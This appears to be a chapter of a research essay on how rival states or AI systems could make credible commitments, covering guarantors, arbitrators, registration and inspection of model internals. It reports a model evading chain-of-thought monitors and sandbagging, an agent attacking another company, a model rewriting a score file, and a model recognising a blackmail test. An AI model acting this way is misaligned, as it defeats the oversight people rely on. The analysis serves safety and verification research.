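Advocates of "law-following AI" want developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally, even when their owners tell them to. The two developers could then agree to use only such agents, let a neutral inspector check them confidentially, and instruct the agents to treat the agreement as binding on them. The advocates do not claim that this would guarantee compliance. Much would also depend on the inspector, who would have to establish that an agent really refuses illegal instructions.

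There is also a legal gap, because the law places duties on persons and AI agents aren't persons (O'Keefe 2025, *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*). An agent told to follow the law therefore has, at present, no legal duties of its own to follow. A treaty could get around this by listing what each side's agents must refuse to do.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the attack as autonomous and cite it as an example of the risks from agents whose aims differ from what people intended.

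If OpenAI had signed a promise not to attack other companies, an attack by agents acting on their own would have put the company in breach. Victims can't easily tell an accidental attack from an ordered one, so an agreement that excused accidents would invite dishonest organisations to order attacks and call them accidents. The organisation would therefore have to answer for its agents whatever it had intended.

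The incident was also easier to trace than most will be. Pearson notes that OpenAI had both created the model and used it, which is unusual. When one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third person runs it, each can plausibly blame the others.

### Registering AI agents

Several legal scholars want to make AI agents traceable before anyone has to decide who pays for the harm they cause. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action by an AI agent to a human or company, much as banks must establish who their customers are. "Thick" identification picks out the agent itself, as an entity with stable goals, so that a penalty can influence its behaviour directly. They compare this to the case of a shop worker who commits a murder. The employer may share the blame, but the law also punishes the worker, who foresaw the death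 and could have prevented it by not acting.

The proposed "A-corp" would be a corporation with human owners and AI managers. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The government would issue each A-corp a digital key, and only acts authorized with that key would count as the corporation's. The AI manager holding the key could delegate limited powers to other agents. Since agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, a court that could seize the corporation's assets would have some influence over whichever agents controlled those assets.

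Because the promise belongs to the corporation, nobody has to decide whether two versions of a model are the same agent, which neatly handles copying and succession. A new model that takes over the key also takes over the corporation's contracts and debts, as a new chief executive does. A copy without the key can't sign anything.

Arbel and colleagues go further and predict that A-corps will develop consistent goals, because managers will share power only with agents whose goals match their own, and corporations that choose badly will run out of money. This is speculative. Natural selection among companies takes time and many failures, and a failing A-corp could do serious damage before it goes bankrupt. An agent that expected to gain everything from one breach would also have little reason to care about its corporation's assets.

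On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a short version of the A-corp proposal by the same three scholars, welcomes the bill's rule that these companies must pay for the harm their agents cause. But the bill requires no registry, digital keys or disclosure of who ultimately owns the company, so victims may be unable to find out whose agents harmed them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to the idea of such companies, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial and political system. The three scholars reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that credentials the state can revoke would restrain them. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes registration modelled on company law. As an incentive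 to register agents, their owners would get limited liability, which courts could set aside when necessary.

An agent could avoid all this by operating unregistered. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would fall short, and want the law to make registration compulsory in fields such as finance and health care. They would enforce it at points agents can hardly avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power. That might work for commercial agents inside a functioning state, but it would not help one government identify another's agents, because no registrar has authority over both and neither would hand over a list of its military systems.

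## Outside guarantors

Two governments that recognise no common authority can still invite a third to help for a limited purpose. At the end of the war in Rhodesia in 1979, rebel fighters had to gather at known assembly points, where the Rhodesian army could have attacked them. The rebels signed the peace agreement only after Britain promised to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers and keep them there until a new government took office. Walter recounts in her study of how civil wars end that Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, later called the soldiers' presence at the assembly points vital because it stopped the army from attacking.

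A guarantor can do three separate jobs, even if one army does them all. Protecting the weaker side requires someone on the spot, checking compliance requires access and expertise, and punishing breaches requires superior strength. A guarantor that can no longer do one of these jobs may still be able to do another.

### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 percent ended in a negotiated settlement that lasted at least five years, whereas 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire.

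Outside powers guaranteed a settlement in six of the wars, and all six settlements held. Only two of the other 35 wars ended in a settlement, but that comparison overstates the effect of guarantees because in most of the 35 nobody negotiated and there was nothing to guarantee. Among the wars with serious talks, settlements held in all six with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one.

The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Colombia's rival parties had fought through small bands of armed peasants, and Yemen's royalists had to recruit tribes for each large operation. They had no armies of their own to disband, so peace did not leave them defenceless. This fits Walter's theory, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits only two cases.

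The guarantees ranged from Haile Selassie's personal promise to the Sudanese rebels, which came with a detailed power-sharing agreement, to the 14,000 American soldiers sent to Lebanon in 1958. Walter thinks a guarantor is believable if it has its own reasons to care about the outcome, has enough force, and shows it is willing to use that force, for example by stationing soldiers where any attack would hit them. The guarantor doesn't have to be neutral. White Rhodesians seem to have felt safer because they thought Britain was on their side.

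Walter (1997), in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War*, repeated the count with a stricter definition of civil war and two more years of data. Of the resulting 29 wars, 29 percent ended in a lasting settlement, compared with 60 percent of wars between states. Seventeen of the 29 led to serious talks and 13 to a signed agreement, but only eight agreements lasted five years. Enemies who held serious talks could usually agree on terms, and the trouble came in carrying them out. She notes that American unions and employers settle 85 percent of their negotiations, but courts can enforce their agreements.

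### Whether the guarantors caused the peace

Outside states might offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway, and then get the credit for it. Walter checked for this in the individual negotiations. If guarantees were a formality, enemies who had settled their disputes would have made peace without worrying about them. In Uganda in December 1985, the government and the rebels agreed on a joint army and how to divide its leadership, and they asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for a peacekeeping force. Britain and Canada declined, and the two sides never carried out the agreement. In Chad, the factions formed a unity government in November 1979, but a promised force from Guinea, Benin and Congo did not arrive on schedule, and the government collapsed by the following March.

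Chad also shows a weakness in Walter's count, which treats it as a war without a guarantee because the force did not come when it should have. A party deciding whether to sign has only the promise to go on, so counting a broken promise as no guarantee makes guarantors look more reliable than they are. The six successes also include Lebanon in 1976, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. Guarantees probably did help, but a record of six successes in six cases exaggerates how much.

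*External intervention in civil wars*, a thesis on wars that began between 1940 and 2007, argues that a promise to protect someone is unlikely to be enough by itself, so it tests a stricter definition of a guarantee alongside the usual one.

The evidence on United Nations peacekeeping is broader. Fearon (2017), in *Civil War & the Current International System*, counts UN missions in 21 of the 51 civil wars that ended after 1991. On average, the missions went to places where peace was harder to keep, which probably makes peacekeeping look less effective than it is. Even so, several studies find that peace lasted longer where they went. Fearon also lists disasters, including massacres in Bosnia and Rwanda that happened close to peacekeepers who were too few or had too weak a mandate to stop them.

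Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, reviews this literature and concludes that military peacekeeping can play a key role if outsiders coordinate it with power-sharing and measures to build trust. He finds it much harder to show that mediation has any effect. Hampson, in *Nurturing Peace*, studied five peace processes, including El Salvador's, and found that durable settlements depended on outsiders who stayed engaged while the parties carried out the terms.

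It is less clear whether a guarantor has to be armed. In her study of the 41 wars, Walter thought that observers without military backing would do little good. But in *Committing to Peace* (2001), she argues that promises become believable if a third party is willing to enforce or verify demobilisation and the sides also share power. If verification is sometimes enough, a guarantor could be useful even to parties it couldn't defeat.

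Before 1989 the UN ran fewer than four missions a year on average, most of them between states. Since 1993 it has run about seventeen a year. According to Fearon, the number rose because the five permanent members of the Security Council began to cooperate when the Cold War ended. But the United States and China, the two states most likely to need a guarantor for an agreement about advanced AI, are both permanent members.

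### When a party outgrows its guarantor

Rhodesia was never going to become stronger than Britain in the few months that mattered. An AI party might overtake its guarantor while the agreement was still in force. Suppose the guarantor starts out k times as strong as the party it restrains, the party's strength doubles every d months, and the guarantor's doubles every g months. If the party grows faster, it catches up after

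log₂(k) / (1/d − 1/g) months

A guarantor that starts ten times as strong as a party and doubles its strength every year loses its lead in about 20 months if the party doubles its strength every four months. The lead lasts about 40 months if the guarantor starts a hundred times as strong, or if it starts ten times as strong but doubles every six months. Even a huge lead therefore doesn't last long against a rival that grows faster. Real strength is not a single number, and armies and factories do not double in four months, so this calculation applies best to what a party could do with software alone.

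The weaker side can make the same calculation, so a guarantee that expires in month 20 may be worth little to it in month one. Walter describes something similar in Laos and Vietnam in the 1970s, where outside forces left after a settlement, often on a date announced in advance. Each time, fighting resumed soon afterwards.

The guarantor also has to act in time. Punishment can work only if the other side discovers the cheating and the guarantor responds within the breakout time, which is how long the cheater needs to gain an advantage the other side cannot undo. Soldiers already in place can respond at once, but Chad's peacekeepers had still not arrived months later. If an AI party could disable a rival's networks within days, a guarantor that had to call a meeting first would be too slow.

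A guarantor could manage with less strength if it controlled something the party needed, such as electricity, data centres or new chips.

| What the guarantor controls | What it can do after a breach | How soon it takes effect | How the party could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Shut down the party's data centres | Hours | Build its own generators, or move its weights elsewhere |
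| Data centres | Switch off or seize the chips | Hours to days | Keep hidden chips, or rent computing power abroad |
| Chip factories | Stop the party from buying more chips | Months to years | Stockpile chips, or use existing ones more efficiently |

Control over chip factories would be a good way to slow a long, steady rise, but it would not stop an attack already under way. Control over electricity could stop an attack if the guarantor noticed it in time and the system was still running in data centres the guarantor controlled. Cutting off the original site would achieve much less once somebody had copied the weights to another country. A country with important chip factories might also depend on one of the parties for its own defence, which would make it difficult for that country to punish that party.

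Protection may be easier for AI systems than for people in one respect. A guarantor could keep a copy of a weaker system's weights and reserve hardware to run it, so that a rival could not destroy the system for good. No guarantor could do this for a guerrilla army. The AI system could still lose its money, data centres and influence, and it would have to trust the guarantor not to leak the copy or run it for other purposes.

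This is a problem mainly for the two strongest states, or for AI systems that had overtaken every state, because they would have no one stronger to act as guarantor.

### An arbitrator that only checks

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how AI systems might commit to promises when none of them dominates the rest. They could jointly build an arbitrator, much more capable than any of them, to examine each one and judge whether it intends to keep a promise. Building it together would make it hard for any one of them to bias it secretly. Leskelä limits the arbitrator to checking, since the parties would no longer be independent rivals if one system could punish them all.

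An arbitrator without police powers should also be easier to agree on, because the parties would not have to accept a common set of laws. They would only have to think that being able to make believable promises would benefit them on balance. The arrangement would work better for promises than for threats, because both sides have a reason to help verify a promise, but the target of a threat has no reason to help prove it is sincere.

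AI companies or safety organisations could build the arbitrator, or AI systems could build it themselves early in their deployment. A single system that others already trusted more than most might also take on the role in return for resources or security. This last option would be the least reassuring, since that system would have aims of its own.

A more capable system might be unable to understand a less capable one. Leskelä points out that the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and people have about 86 billion, yet researchers still cannot explain most of what the worm's nervous system does. An arbitrator would probably have to judge a system partly by its origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The worm comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because an arbitrator that had a system's weights could run it thousands of times in invented situations, which nobody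 can do with a living animal. But a system that recognised that these situations were tests could behave well in them. Examining a system's internal workings might help, if researchers can make the methods reliable.

The arbitrator could also be too expensive. It must stay well ahead of its users, so it has to grow as they do, and they have to pay for that growth. They will pay only while the agreements it makes possible are worth more than it costs. Leskelä suggests that the expense might be temporary, since the systems could make their most valuable agreements early and then abide by them. That seems optimistic where power keeps shifting or developers keep editing their models, because last year's verdict would be weak evidence about this year's system. A party that was gaining power quickly could also stop paying once it no longer needed anyone's trust.

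An arbitrator that found a party untrustworthy could only warn the others. The warning would help a party that could still defend itself or back out of the agreement, but it would come too late for one that had already disarmed, which is the party that needs a guarantor in a civil war. An arbitrator would therefore be a good substitute for a guarantor between states that keep their own forces, or between AI systems that keep their own hardware, but a poor one between parties that had merged their resources.

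### Trust passed along a chain

Leskelä also describes an arrangement that takes fewer resources and needs no central system. If systems A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because they have a long history together, B can vouch for A and C to each other, even though they have no direct reason for trust. Larger networks could work the same way, with systems paying one another for evaluations. Game theorists have methods for sharing the gains from cooperation that give more to members who connect the others, so B could earn something for vouching.

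A chain of trust becomes less reliable with each added link. If each link is 95 percent reliable and failures are independent, a chain of four links fails about 19 percent of the time, and one of five about 23 percent. The rival in the earlier example, which could tolerate a 20 percent risk, could therefore rely on four links but not five.

Using several go-betweens would help. If two of them each wrongly vouch for a cheat one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will do so only one time in a hundred. But two copies of the same model would probably miss the same things, so asking both would add almost nothing. Leskelä's example, in which A trusts B because the two are alike, has the same problem. Shared components make B easier for A to understand, but also give both systems the same blind spots.

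A go-between might also lie, especially if its friend C had offered it a share of the winnings. Leskelä considers it shaky to apply this model to practical scenarios, and notes that the available links depend mostly on how the systems were created. Human researchers could create some links deliberately, for instance by having rival laboratories develop a few components together. Such a network could support modest trades among many systems, but a single false assurance about a decisive advantage could be fatal.

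### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

Existing arrangements between AI developers and governments provide some of what a guarantor would. Until February 2026 Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then rewrote its policy so that it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No outsider had the power to hold Anthropic to the pledge, so the company could change it. The new condition follows from the commitment problem, because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to those that don't. A guarantor that could make competitors pause too would remove this reason not to pause.

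In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). These evaluators come closest to Leskelä's arbitrator because they check without punishing. However, they are people who would be examining systems that may outperform them at many tasks. They would also work inside a company with its permission, which it could presumably withdraw. Their value as a guarantee would therefore depend on whether they could tell outsiders what they found and whether outsiders would notice if they had to leave.

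The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed with President Trump on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), though Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The auditors could check compliance if they were independent of the companies that pay them. The United States government is strong enough to punish an American company, so it meets Walter's condition about force. But the signatories have little reason to expect punishment under a voluntary agreement, and each may wonder whether the others will keep to it when a rival's new model is selling well. If Congress made these commitments law, the companies would have an ordinary guarantor.

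No law could enforce commitments between the United States and China. After a summit in September, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help one side explain that an attack by its AI agents was an accident, but the other side would have no independent way to check. Neither government has promised to limit its AI development under this arrangement, so for now a guarantor would have nothing to enforce.

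## Inspecting AI internals in place of a guarantor

Two rivals might manage without a stronger party to guarantee their agreement if each could see whether the other intended to keep it. Human negotiators have never been able to inspect each other's intentions directly. But whoever holds an AI system's weights has every number that determines how it behaves. An inspector with access to them could copy the system, run it in invented situations and record its activations, the values it computes while processing an input.

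Unlike a guarantor, an inspection doesn't make a breach unprofitable, so it has to show that the system would keep the agreement anyway. That could change the outcome of the example in which the rising side's odds of winning a war go from 50 to 90 percent in a year. The declining side in that example expected its rival to take whatever it could, so it fought at once for an expected 4. If an inspection suggests that the rival will probably keep to an equal split, peace may become the better choice. Receiving half the benefits permanently is worth 5 today, while a breach next year would leave the declining side with 0.8 (a tenth of the 8 that survives a war). It does better to keep the peace if it thinks the chance of that breach is below about 26 percent.

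Inspectors only have to reduce doubt about a system's trustworthiness to an acceptable level, not eliminate it. That level would be much lower if a breach could mean annihilation.

### What an inspector would have to establish

If two states promise never to let their AI agents attack each other's military networks, and each may inspect the other's agents, the inspector has to establish four things. The agent must intend to comply, not just say so when asked. It must still comply under temptation, for instance when an attack looks sure to succeed or its own commanders order one. It must be the system the other state uses, not a well-behaved copy kept for inspectors. It must not have arranged a breach through another system, say by leaving instructions for another agent or helping to train a successor that never made the promise.

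Most published research bears on intentions. There are a few results on temptation, and very little on the last two.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many current models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read it for signs of misconduct. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this check valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

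It has since become less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the accompanying document reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* says OpenAI measured monitorability both without interfering and while giving the model a reason to evade the monitors.

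Under that second condition, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It also had more control over what it wrote. The news site Forkast puts that control at 60.9 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

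OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That may be a real improvement, but fewer flags are harder to interpret when a model has become better at keeping incriminating remarks out of what monitors read. A treaty inspector still has to plan for the adversarial condition, because the rival may have told its system to evade inspection.

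Part of the change may come from how Astra is built. According to Forkast, it uses "recurrent depth", an opaque design whose traces are harder to read. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (Fortune, 2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

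Such a standard would also have a commitment problem, since a developer that adopted the more efficient design would gain an advantage over those that kept the readable one. But compliance might be easier to verify than good intentions, because anyone who can examine a model's code and weights can see how it is built. Rivals that want to rely on inspection would probably need such a standard first.

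### Probes that look for deception

A model's activations may contain information that it leaves out of its text, and linear probes take the least compute of the tools for reading them. To build a probe, researchers record activations while a model gives honest and deceptive answers. They then choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones, and use that sum to score new answers. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

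Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes scored 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from the training examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses their test cases, which include deliberate underperformance and lies about insider trading. However, the answers still have to be labeled as deceptive or not, and in that later study another AI model, GPT-4o, labeled them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.999 for a very small model on clean data.

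A probe with a high score can still miss many deceptions when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents that used tools while under pressure to mislead. For falsified reports, its AUROC was 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2 percent of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive records, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. A broader detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9 percent at the 2 percent threshold.

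A rival wants to know how far a clean result should lower its suspicion. If p is the chance it gave to deception beforehand, h the share of deceptive systems the test catches and f the share of honest ones it wrongly flags, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Suspicion before the inspection | After a clean result: 56.8% caught, 2% false alarms | After a clean result: 18.9% caught, 1% false alarms | After a clean result: 95% caught, 1% false alarms |
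|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 26% | 2% |
| 50% | 31% | 45% | 5% |
| 80% | 64% | 77% | 17% |

The last column describes a hypothetical detector, to show what inspectors would need. With the 26 percent limit from the example, the real probe at its better setting could reassure a rival whose initial suspicion was below about 45 percent. A more suspicious rival would still attack.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because the 2 percent false-alarm rate applies to each turn, while the 56.8 percent applies to a whole record. If alarms on different turns were independent, an honest agent that took ten turns would set off at least one about 18 percent of the time, and the two states would have to argue about each alarm. The calculation also assumes that a system planning a breach would do something deceptive while the inspectors were watching.

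*AgentDecept* ran records of a Gemini model's conduct through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. Inspectors could do the same with a rival's logs without seeing its weights, but they would learn only what the logs contain.

A probe can also mislead people about what a model knows. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examined models that answered falsely, including one that had learned to do so because training rewarded it. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive occasions scored a perfect 1.000 at the model's last layer, so the model still represented the truth when it lied. But probes fitted only on occasions when the model complied scored near zero on its lies, which could wrongly suggest that the truth was missing. These probes had probably learned to detect the model's answer instead of the truth, because the two are always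 the same when a model complies.

Inspectors need examples of a system lying as well as behaving well to calibrate a probe, but a party that wants to look trustworthy will supply examples of good behavior. Calibration on one rival's system also may not carry over to another's, because an apparent difference between models trained to deceive and models told to deceive did not recur in other model families.

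### Retraining a copy to confess

An inspector who holds a copy can also try to make it more honest and then question it. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried this at Anthropic in five settings where Claude models made false statements they had probably recognised as false. In two settings the researchers used an ordinary model under pressure to lie. In the other three they trained the model to deny a secret instruction, to conceal a goal, or to do badly at mathematics unless the question included a password. They used no labelled examples of these lies, because real inspectors would seldom have any.

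The best method tested was to train the model on unrelated confessions. In one example, a model instructed to play down car faults admits this when a customer asks. The training raised average honesty from 27 to 52 percent, and to 65 percent when combined with a prompt to be honest. Lie detection improved less. Asking a model whether a transcript contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking the retrained version gave 0.88. Probes did worse than either.

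The method made the least progress on the concealed goal, the setting most like a treaty inspection. Retraining raised honesty there to 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for prompting. On the password model, the best combination of methods recovered 58 percent of the hidden ability. When the researchers had this model continue the conversation, it disowned 77 percent of its wrong answers but also 40 percent of its correct ones, so an inspector who believed every confession would accuse many honest systems.

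Wang and colleagues add that they trained some of the models to lie but did not train them to defend the lies consistently. A government that expected inspectors would have strong reason to prepare its system better.

### Words a model has in mind but does not write

Anthropic researchers described another way of reading activations in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at any stage of a model's processing into a list of words. The researchers first work out how a small change at that stage would alter the activations at the final stage, then average this over a thousand prompts. If h stands for the activations at one layer and h_final for those at the last, they calculate

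J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying h by J estimates how h affects everything the model might write afterwards. The model's last step, which turns activations into word scores, then ranks the words that h makes the model more likely to write at some point, though it may never write any of them.

In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in the readout. The researchers also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Across 40 benign coding requests, the readout at the start of its replies included words such as "fake" and "secretly", while an unaffected model showed essentially none.

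That second result is relevant to temptation because the warning signs appeared before the model had done anything wrong. But the lens showed no such signs on requests unrelated to programming. The bad disposition was also limited to programming, so inspectors might have to guess which situations would lead a system to cheat before they could see any sign of it.

An elaborate breach may show up because planning something new seems to depend on activity that the lens can read. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing that activity left Claude able to write fluently but reduced its ability to reason in several steps almost to zero. However, the readable part accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the researchers accept that a well-practised kind of misconduct might bypass it. The lens also has trouble with ideas that the model can't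 express as a single word or word fragment.

The words in a model's readout can't show by themselves what it will do. In a test described below, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "leverage" and "blackmail" in its readout and never attempted blackmail. An agent that took a treaty seriously would presumably have to represent an attack to avoid one. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical study with the opposite problem. There was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal representations and how often the model's output reflected it.

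Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reproduced the lens's main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he predicts that the lens will be moderately useful for auditing, mainly by suggesting explanations that auditors hadn't thought of. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and would not be surprised if it were no help in any given investigation. He thinks almost no existing method does better. False alarms are a bigger problem in a treaty inspection, where one could end the treaty, than in an audit inside a friendly company, where the auditor has time to follow them up.

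### When the system recognises the test

In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. If the runs were independent, an inspector could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of blackmail attempts was below about 1.7 percent.

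But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and in 71 percent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that when the activations linked to about thirty such words were suppressed, the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7 percent. The model's clean record was therefore partly due to its recognising the test, and running the test thousands more times would not have helped.

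In most of the altered runs the model still refused, and said that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. This is better evidence of good intentions than the original 180 runs, because the model no longer seemed to think it was being watched. Inspectors can remove an AI's suspicion, repeat the same temptation and count the results, which they could not do with a diplomat. This is probably the best argument for inspection in place of a guarantor, but it depends on finding all the relevant signals, and the researchers may have left some in place.

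Other models recognise tests too. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also tracks how often the model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, but counts only written reasoning. This becomes a poorer measure of test awareness as models write down less of their reasoning.

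### Inspectors weaker than the system they inspect

The people who produced these results worked for the company that built the model, had complete access to it and could take months. Inspectors from a rival state would have only a few days with an unfamiliar system, perhaps one that outperformed anything they had at home. Astra suggests that the inspectors' disadvantage could grow, since the more capable model also had more control over what it revealed. Inspectors could use AI systems of their own, but they would then have to trust those systems, and the strongest ones might belong to the party under inspection.

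Konrad and colleagues think nobody should expect so much of internal inspection. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying on examinations, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They argue that AI should be permitted on similar terms. Each permission should cover one specific use, which outsiders can check and monitor. Someone must be responsible for the results, the people affected must be able to appeal, and the authorities must be able to revoke the permission.

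That seems right for hospitals and banks. But responsibility, appeal and revocation all need an authority above the parties, and rivals turn to inspection because they lack one. They could still monitor each other, and each could leave the agreement if it saw something it disliked. So rivals have to rely on inspection more than hospitals and banks do, with less to support it. As with an arbitrator's verdict, relying on inspection would be safer for parties that had kept their own forces.

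### Inspecting a model without handing it over

No state would reassure a rival by sending it the weights of its best system, because the rival could run the copy and become a bigger threat. The two sides could instead test the model inside a sealed machine that neither controls alone.

The owner first computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single weight. The owner can publish this string because nobody can work backwards from it to the weights. Both sides then examine a computer with no outside connection, at a neutral site. The owner loads the weights and the inspectors load their tests, without either seeing what the other has loaded. The machine checks that the weights match the fingerprint, runs the tests, prints the results in a format agreed beforehand and erases everything.

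Very little could leak this way. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain a thousand bits, whereas a model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion. But even one bit can matter if it reveals, for example, whether the system can break into a certain kind of network, and that knowledge could also prompt a weaker rival to attack at once. The tests should therefore report on conduct and reveal as little as possible about ability. Word lists from a tool like the Jacobian lens would reveal more than yes-or-no answers, so the machine would have to reduce them to a verdict before printing anything.

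The inspectors also need secrecy, because an owner who knew the tests could train the model to pass them. Both sides have to trust the machine, which is difficult if one of them supplied the chips. A secure enclave (a protected part of a chip that can certify what code it runs) might help.

Matching fingerprints prove only that the inspectors tested the registered weights. To find out whether the state uses those weights in its daily work, the inspectors could require its computers to log every input and output, then rerun a random sample on the sealed copy. If another model had produced one answer in a hundred, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of its answers. If it had produced one in ten thousand, the chance would be 3 percent, so the checks could miss an attack on a command network, which might take only a handful of actions. The method also requires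 complete logs. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools too, so the registered fingerprint would have to cover those, and the state would need to register every update.

### A clean model and an unknown number of others

All of this evidence concerns the system in the sealed machine. A state could pass every test while keeping a second system elsewhere, and the first system's activations would not necessarily reveal it.

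Suppose the rival sees a 15 percent chance that a hidden system exists and would be used against it. To keep its total doubt under the 26 percent limit, it must put the chance that the inspected system would cheat below about 13 percent. With the real probe at its better setting, it could get there only if it initially put that chance below about 26 percent, compared with 45 percent if there were no hidden system. Once the chance of a hidden system passes 26 percent, even a perfect inspection of the declared system can't keep the peace.

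Inspectors could question the declared system about undeclared ones. An agent that helped train a successor or passed instructions to another agent might have traces of this in its saved memory, and retraining it to answer candidly might reveal some of them. But a model retains nothing from a task unless somebody saves the record or trains the model on it. An owner planning a secret second system would have good reason to keep the declared one away from it, and inspectors would then have to search for the data centre housing the secret system.

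## Conditional agreements between programs that read each other

An inspector can estimate whether an AI system will keep an ordinary promise. Software also allows promises that depend on what the other side has really committed to, because two programs can each take the other's code as input and examine it before acting. When two people say "I will if you will", neither can check that the other means it.

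### Cooperation between identical programs

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two sides each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. For rival states, cooperating might mean leaving the other's networks alone, and defecting might mean attacking them. The table gives the traditional payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | The other side cooperates | The other side defects |
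|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). So both defect and score 1 each, although each would score 3 if both cooperated.

Suppose each side submits a program to choose for it, and a shared computer shows each program the other's code before running both. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, considered a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it, both get 3. A side that submitted anything else would face a program that defects, and could get at most 1. Neither side gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they meet only once. A stable outcome between players who submit programs that can read each other is called a program equilibrium.

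A pair of programs that always defect is also stable, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, so the sides still have to settle on the better pair.

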